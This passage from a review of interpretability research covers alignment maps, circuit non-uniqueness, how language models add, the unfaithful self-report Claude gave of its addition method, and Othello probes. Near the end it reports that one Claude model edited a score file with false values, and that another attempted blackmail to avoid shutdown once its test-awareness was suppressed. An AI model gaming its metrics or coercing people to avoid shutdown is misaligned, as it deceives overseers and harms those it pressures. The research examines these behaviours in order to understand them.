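A perfect map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility, starting with the equality task. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the network's third layer, and this drop had seemed to show where the network keeps F and L. With a more flexible map, itself a small reversible neural network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network being explained had random, untrained weights, the most flexible map made it agree with the algorithm in more than 80 per cent of swaps.

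The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models built for research. Each prompt names two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. A flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. None of these models could do the task, and the two smallest could not do it even after training.

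These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. The map probably learned the task itself. It had several layers of its own and was trained on the algorithm's answers, so the random network only had to supply information about the words and pass an answer to the output.

A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence about the network. If networks that run the algorithm always get a perfect score, and one in ten other networks do too, a perfect score multiplies the odds that the network runs the algorithm by ten. If all other networks also get a perfect score, the odds stay the same. The result resembles pseudo-robustness, because the researchers fitted the map to make the algorithm and the network agree.

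A low score can also mislead. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50 per cent with every map they tried, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. They suspect they missed it because their flexible map was too small.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Limiting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to search through their possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when two binary inputs differ. They searched for explanations in two ways.

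In the circuit-first search, they removed parts of the network and kept the 85 circuits that still answered correctly on their own. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. In the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

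An invented network with three hidden neurons shows how two labels can fit one neuron. The network adds 1 to the first neuron's value, then subtracts the third neuron's value and three times the second's. A result above zero means the inputs differ.

| Inputs | Number of 1s | Both are 1 | Both are 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

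If we count 1 and 2 as "on" for the first neuron, it is an OR gate, and the network checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. If we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate, and the network checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0. Both descriptions fit every input, but the neuron counts the 1s. Some of the labellings in the search may conflict only because the search required each neuron to be a logic gate.

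The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Median number found | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Placements of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

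Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition seems too broad, because a network can compute the same thing in two places, and either place may be enough to produce the answer. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that the network relies on one place and not the other. Two different algorithms for the same neurons are a more serious problem.

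They conclude that the field's usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the smallest circuit would not solve this. It would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They acknowledge that large language models may differ from their tiny networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

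### Larger models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that it does not disappear, by proving that circuits with few parts in common can reproduce the same behaviour. The argument depends on the enormous number of possible circuits. Suppose 30 components each push an answer up or down by at most 1. They form about a billion subsets, whose totals lie in a range no more than 30 wide. Dividing that range into steps of a millionth puts an average of about 36 subsets in each step. Subsets with nearly equal totals give the same answer unless the decision is very close.

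*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. From the argument about totals, we would expect the opposite, since a confident answer can tolerate larger errors, so that argument may not give the main reason for alternatives in practice. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activity with activity from other inputs.

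It matters whether the alternatives do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. If so, a researcher may misidentify the parts that matter but still describe their function correctly. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different, equally defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable. In that case, the description of what the parts do also depends on the researcher's choices.

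### Restricting the map

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple maps. The strictest choice is to copy whole neurons with no translation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) did this with 30 recurrent networks that tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the test revealed differences between them. The smallest set that could transfer the answer in more than 90 per cent of swaps contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. However, the test can miss variables that a network spreads across many neurons.

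Linear maps, which include rotations, can find many of those. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when training was complete, roughly when the model became good at the task, which is how an informative test should behave. But linear maps miss anything that a network stores in another form. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of a pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size.

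Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia's next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so following one would not help a model write good English.

An invented example shows how such a match arises. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, n for grammatical number and g for gender, and the model writes a plural verb only if n is above zero. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −1 after each, while g is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman". A reversible linear map turns this state into u = g and w = n − g, so after "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we copy u = 1 from "the woman" and leave w at 0, translating back gives n = w + u = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Changing gender changes n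 only because we defined w as n − g and held it fixed.

A rotation cannot stretch distances, so in this example it could raise n no higher than 0, the border between singular and plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

They found a more troubling case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. An earlier hypothesis held that the model has a variable for carrying a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not produce this change reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did. Yet when the researchers removed those two coordinates, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two at random. The model seems to add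 almost as well without the supposed variable, though it may have compensated for the loss, and it could still represent the carry in some other way.

They also moved the model's state around the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded its answers. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the original sentences already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs. For the parasite features, one direction separated the inputs, but a perpendicular direction changed the output. This check is easy to picture with two coordinates but would be harder with hundreds.

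### New inputs and simpler maps

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map worked on new sentences that reused the names from training, but failed when the names were new too. The parasite features also passed on new sentences, so passing a test on new inputs does not rule out a false match.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem mainly on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map connects the two, but deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation of the network. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by working out F and L, we should expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. An explanation that predicts this is more useful than one that fits only the original pictures. They cite work in which linear maps helped predict how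 a language model would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

Deciding which inputs belong to the same task is difficult. A child who fails with arrows may have learned a narrower rule, or may not have understood the arrows. A failure on new names is similarly ambiguous, because the map may have learned too little from its examples even if the network uses the algorithm.

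A third option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps did so only later in training. The complexity needed for a match therefore fell as the model learned, which is informative even though the best score hardly changed.

But nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. Suppose one map scores 90 per cent with 1,000 adjustable numbers and another scores 99 per cent with 100,000. With a penalty of one percentage point per 10,000 numbers, the simpler map wins by 89.9 to 89, but with one point per 20,000, the complex map wins by 94 to 89.95. Researchers can avoid choosing a penalty by running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If a map scores as well on the copy, its score is not evidence of what the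 trained network learned.

### Keeping several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, provided each one helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But two explanations of a network may agree on every input tested so far and disagree on the next one, so researchers who keep both should look for an input on which the explanations disagree.

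An explanation that is not good enough to predict what a network does can also still be good enough to control it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable. Someone can use the false gender variable to make Pythia write a plural verb, but would get the wrong answer from it about which verb Pythia will write after "the woman" when nobody intervenes.

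## Addition in large language models: internal mechanism against the model's own account

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word, a number or a piece of either. Given "36+59=", it can produce "95" without writing down any working. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers explained this in three ways: the model rotates numbers around circles, it combines many rules of thumb, or it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. When researchers asked one model how it did the addition, it described the method children learn at school, which matches none of these explanations.

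### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. All three models take each number in this range as a single token, so they never receive its digits separately.

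The researchers examined GPT-J's internal state for each number just after the first layer. Part of the state rose steadily with the number, and other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore described the state for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, these quantities would trace a helix as a increases, circling while climbing steadily. The researchers call the version with four periods a generalised helix.

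They propose that the models add numbers by adding the angles on each circle, using the Clock algorithm known from small networks trained on modular addition.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it ends in 95 |

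Only 95 and 195 fit, and the part of the state that rises steadily rules out 195. The other rows are useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last row's circle, so a small error there could turn 95 into 94. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding along a straight line that fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly. For answers below 100, this method got fewer than 20 per cent of sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent.

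If each circle contributes one cosine to an answer's score, the correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 85 and 105 score 3.81 and 94 and 96 score 1.12. Errors of exactly ten should therefore be the most common. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is ten too low 46 per cent of the time and ten too high 28 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for answers that are ten too low to come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, which is where a forgotten carry would produce this error. They attribute the errors to the step that turns the finished sum into scores for possible answers.

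To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's state for the new number with the helix formula's nine-quantity description of the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, or 86 per cent of the 8.34 gained by inserting the real state. A standard nine-number summary of the state raised it by 6.13. The effect vanished when they fitted the same formula to the numbers in shuffled order. This control is useful because a formula flexible enough to fit anything would also have worked with shuffled numbers.

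When GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, attention copies the helices that represent them to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80 per cent of the test prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly 75 per cent of their performance.

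But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the neurons combine two angles into one. The Pizza algorithm from the small networks also produces the combined angle, so finding a helix for the sum does not show that the model used the Clock algorithm. In Llama, the helix for the sum explained less, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and reported the smaller Llama in most detail. To find the parts that matter, they replaced one part's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then tested these parts by replacing the activity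 of all the others with its average. For addition, six attention heads and the blocks of neurons kept 97 per cent of the right answer's score, on a scale where averaging everything gives zero. In the second half of the model, 200 neurons per layer were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers being added and looked for a rule. One neuron responded when the first number was below 50, another when either number left a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and another when the sum was between 240 and 270. A computer search matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the model adds by combining them rather than by following a single algorithm.

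As an invented example, a bag of rules for 36 + 59 might contain four rules, each adding one point to a different set of answers: numbers from 70 to 100, numbers from 90 to 120, odd numbers, and multiples of 5. The correct answer, 95, gets four points, and no other answer gets more than three. If the neurons for the odd-number rule don't activate, 90, 95 and 100 tie with three points each.

When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons that matched a rule, accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. This supports the rule, which predicted which problems would be affected. But it doesn't show that the rule fully describes the neurons, since nobody replaced them with the rule and measured how much accuracy remained.

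Wrong answers seem to come from weak rules rather than missing ones. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

### Two paths through Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million "features", many of them easier to interpret, stand in for the neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output. They removed weak connections and grouped similar features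 by hand.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On the rough path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare features like "6 + 9" to entries in a memorised addition table.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path therefore only has to be within 5 of the correct sum, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is exactly ten too low. This account predicts the same typical mistake as the one based on circles, so we can't use GPT-J's errors to determine which is right.

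An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself. They found the "6 + 9" feature active in many texts without a plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from about 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of the volume, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When they replaced the "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9", Claude predicted 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit as its label implies, even where Claude first has to work out that it should add.

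Each graph also contains error nodes, which make up the difference between the replacement model and Claude and which nobody can interpret. The graph doesn't explain why Claude takes information from one token rather than another, because the replacement model copies Claude's attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanism.

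### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The three accounts come with different kinds of evidence, and their percentages measure different things.

| Account | Models | Intervention | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace real activity with the formula | 86% of the effect of one number's state and about 75% of the main neurons' performance, both in GPT-J |
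| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Silence the neurons that match a rule | Parts that keep 97% of the answer's score and rules for 91% of the main neurons, both in Llama3-8B |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or swap features | No overall share |

The 97 per cent figure shows that the researchers found the right parts, but it would be just as high if those parts worked by trigonometry. The 75 per cent figure comes from a harder test, because the formula had to replace the neurons.

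Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same thing at different stages. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

and the neuron responds only when this is above 1.9. For 36 + 59 the input is 2. For 36 + 58 it is 1.81 and for 37 + 58 it is 1.62, so the neuron stays silent. Its input consists of two waves, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would say. Its output is an entry in an addition table, as in Claude, and a rule that Nikankin and colleagues could put in their bag. In the small networks, too, researchers who measured before and after the neurons' nonlinear step described the same neurons differently.

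The matching procedure makes such overlaps easy to miss, because a neuron can match a rule perfectly without responding only to the sums the rule covers. To test whether a neuron follows the rule "the sum ends in 5", Nikankin and colleagues took the problems that activated it most, as many as the rule covers, and required 60 per cent of them to fit the rule. A neuron whose activation is a smooth wave peaking at sums ending in 5 would score 100 per cent, even though sums ending in 4 or 6 activate it at 81 per cent of its maximum.

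All three methods showed that the models process the last digit separately from the rough size. The methods differ enough that their agreement is some evidence of robustness. But the answers are decimal numbers, so neurons close to the output would probably show a base-ten pattern however the model did the addition. Both studies of GPT-J also chose models that read a whole number as one token, and both include the caveat that models that read digits one at a time may work differently.

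The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether the model forms a single representation of the sum. On the Clock account, when GPT-J adds 36 and 59, it has a helix for 95 by about layer 18, and later neurons mostly read that helix. If the model uses an unordered bag of heuristics, its neurons could each respond to 36 and 59 without any shared representation of 95.

The existing results can't settle this because the two groups used different problems. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions, and GPT-J got only 23 per cent of the additions right. Both numbers are below 100 in about 11 per cent of their possible additions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so each group could be right about its own range.

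An experiment could distinguish the accounts if both groups' tests used the same sums. Researchers would run GPT-J on 36 + 59 and, after layer 18, replace the helix for 95 with the helix for 96, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If later neurons read the sum from the helix, the answer should become 96, and then silencing the neurons that favour odd answers would make little difference. If later neurons still respond to 36 and 59 separately, many of them will continue to favour 95, and silencing the neurons that favour odd answers would make a large difference.

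Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's entire state at the last token with a helix representing the sum. At some layers, the helix's nine quantities worked better than a 27-number summary of the real state. The helix therefore contains much of the information later layers need. But the replacement removed everything else from that state, so the result doesn't show what those layers would have used in the original state.

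### What Claude said it had done

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude might have used a different method in this conversation than when given only the sum, so the researchers traced the answer again in the longer prompt and found the same features as before.

The model's reply is partly right, because the graph contains a step that combines 6 with 9. For the tens, however, the reply describes an exact calculation with a carry, while the graph shows an estimate near 92 and no carry. No one could tell from the reply alone which part is correct.

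Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add through changes to its weights that improved its predictions. Its explanation can therefore be a good imitation even if it doesn't describe what those weights do.

The reply is correct if the question is read as asking how to show that 36 + 59 is 95. A teacher would accept it, and a user could rely on it to check the sum. It fails only as a report of the process that produced this answer, so a researcher cannot rely on it to learn how Claude adds.

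The evidence comes from one reply to one sum, and the error nodes could hide a carry. Two results from other models make a hidden carry slightly less likely. GPT-J's errors show no sign of failed carries, and Llama-3.1-8B added almost as well after Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed its supposed carry variable. Neither result is strong evidence about Claude, which may add differently.

A more direct test would be to change the mechanism and check whether the report changes with it. Researchers could replace "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" while Claude works out the sum, so that it answers 98, and then ask how it got that answer. Claude should mention 9 and 9, or 18, if its report depends on the internal steps. If it is copying textbook explanations, it should describe adding 6 and 9 as before, or correct the answer.

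### Which representations reach words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on newer Claude models, but they did not test how the models carry when adding. For each token, they calculated a direction in the model's internal state that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The J-space is their name for the part of the state that a small number of these directions can account for. The J stands for the Jacobian, the table of derivatives used to calculate the directions.

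In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered soccer, but when they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered rugby. They also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

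The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so some link between the two was guaranteed. The more informative result is that the other 93 per cent had little influence on those words. Evidently, much of what a model represents about a concept can have little effect on what it says.

Intermediate results of a calculation can appear in the J-space. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the direction for 21 became dominant first, then 42, then 49. A model might therefore be able to report accurately that it had reached 21. But the sequence doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17, and Claude's mistaken claim about carrying was about that kind of step.

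Numbers are also a difficult case for the method. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words in simple questions, the answers changed much less reliably than when they swapped countries. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not align with the direction for the word.

A model can also use a number through one mechanism and report it through another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages with lines of similar length. When Claude continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked Claude for the line length, numbers did appear there, and in one case it answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't move the line break.

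The report of 46 was correct, but the line break didn't depend on the representation that produced the report. An accurate self-report therefore may not describe what caused the behaviour. Testing whether it does requires changing the reported quantity inside the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained 36 + 59 after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can help, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it generates the next token. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replaced results the model would otherwise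 have had to hold internally.

If so, those steps were part of the calculation, which makes them better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but they can still leave things out. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and its J-space contained "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another test, Opus 4.5 ignored invented search results without comment, while "fake" and "injection" were among the strongest directions in its J-space.

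Sometimes a written remark does correspond to something that affects behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In 71 per cent of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 directions for words and fragments such as "fake" and "scenario", the remark appeared in 3 per cent of runs and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

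Recognising the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, though in most altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks do. Neither the model's written reasoning nor a search for these directions would then reliably reveal it.

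## World models: what probes find against what behaviour shows

A network trained on lists of moves from a board game never receives the board. It could still work out the position after each move, or it could rely on rules of thumb such as "corners are rarely playable early on". Researchers say a network has a world model if it represents the state of whatever produced its data, here the board, and uses that state to make predictions. Some look for world models by reading the network's internal activity, while others set tasks that should be easy with a coherent model and hard without one. The two kinds of test have often given conflicting results.

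### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a neural network's internal activity. For example, to build a probe for one square on a board, researchers run the network on many games and record its activity after each move as a long list of numbers. They label each record with the square's state ("empty", "black" or "white"), train the probe to predict the label, and test it on records they kept out of training. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of neurons, so it can do more of the calculation itself.

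An accurate probe shows that a network's activity contains enough information to compute a quantity, but not that the network computes it. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, and outputs only the larger. A linear probe with both weights set to 1 will output exactly a + b, although the network never adds them. A more powerful probe could combine the numbers in more complicated ways, much as a flexible alignment map can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network.

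Probes can also be accurate because they pick up something simpler than the quantity being predicted. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines claims that language models represent space and time, which are based on probes that can read real-world variables from the models. A predictor given only each item's group captured nearly all the variance. Similarly, someone who knows only that a town is in Norway can guess its latitude fairly well. The paper concludes only that accurate probes are not enough to establish that language models have world models, not that the models lack them.

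### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Another learned from about 110,000 tournament games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Before training, the rate was 93.29 per cent. To test whether the network had memorised games, they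 trained another version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes at every layer. The lowest error rates were as follows.

| Probe | Untrained network | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

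*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board state. The first column is partial evidence against this, because the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, which also receives the moves. But the trained network could still have computed only partial results, which the probe then completed.

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the represented board would change the predicted moves. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and repeated this in later layers, which would otherwise have used information from before the change. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. With the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared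 with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it uses the represented board to choose moves.

A successful edit is weaker evidence that the network stores the board exactly as the probe represents it. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. A probe trained on one version could edit boards from another almost as well as the probe trained on that version, even when the two probes used only moderately similar directions.

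### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

To see why this matters, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so a linear probe for colour would have to separate two cases from two others:

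| m | t | Colour | Weighted sum um + vt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black | u + v |
| −1 | −1 | black | −u − v |
| 1 | −1 | white | u − v |
| −1 | 1 | white | −u + v |

The two black cases always average zero, as do the two white ones, so no choice of u and v puts both black cases above a threshold and both white ones below it. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining m and t, while a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" needs only m.

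With those labels, the linear probe was right about 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 75 per cent with colour labels. Even a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73 per cent of the time, because on average over a game about 34 of the 64 squares have discs.

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer. This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty", to erase a disc, left 0.02. The two linear probes disagreed because the researchers had assumed the network would represent discs by colour, as people do. Since the rules are the same for both players, "mine" and "yours" are at least as natural as labels.

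*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a stricter baseline, which predicts the board from where discs had been placed without working out any colour changes. The published figures imply that this baseline is about 80 per cent accurate for black and white. The linear colour probe did worse than the baseline, and the nonlinear one, at 89 per cent, closed only 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 per cent. The choice of labels therefore affects how strong the evidence for a world model looks, even though both sets describe the same board once we know whose turn it is.

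### A board built from local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to predict legal moves. The edits support the second step but don't explain how the network carries out either one.

A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, finds evidence that the network uses many rules, each about a small part of the board. Under one rule, if someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network becomes more confident that the discs on B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. The report also identifies 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly when one of a few patterns makes a particular move legal. Silencing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its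 move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which is plausible if many neurons contribute to predicting each move.

This resembles the dispute about whether language models add with an algorithm or with heuristics. One reader of the report replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks one after another. If a computer ran them all at once, an observer might mistake them for unrelated rules. Another pointed out that a transformer can't simply update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is available only in a late layer, after the layers that would need it. An Othello game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so combining many partial results may be close to the best it can do. These replies show that a network can use local rules and still represent the board, but not that a short algorithm generates all the rules.

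Nanda and colleagues found a more serious difficulty for the two-step account. For each position, they looked for the first layer where their probes read the whole board correctly, and the first where the network's predictions matched the legal moves. From about halfway through the game, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board readings, and this became more common towards the end. The network may use a simpler method late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are playable. Even then, editing the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves appropriately, leaving an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

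In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were similar across models. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a peculiarity of one network or of supervised probes. However, agreement among internal tests cannot show how any of the models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

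### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that uses only a network's predictions. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one history but not the other.

The usual test, whether the network's next move is legal, can be far too easy. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and play until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

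An invented map with three streets shows how the stricter test works. Corner B is east of corner A, and corner C is north of B. Two-way streets connect all three, so one can drive from A to C either by going east and then north, or by going directly north-east. Starting from A, a flawed network allows these turns, with its favourite first:

| Turns so far | Corner | Turns the network allows | Turns the map allows |
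|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | C | South, south-west | South, south-west |
| North-east | C | South, south-west | South, south-west |
| East, north, south | B | West, north | West, north |
| North-east, south | B | West, east | West, north |

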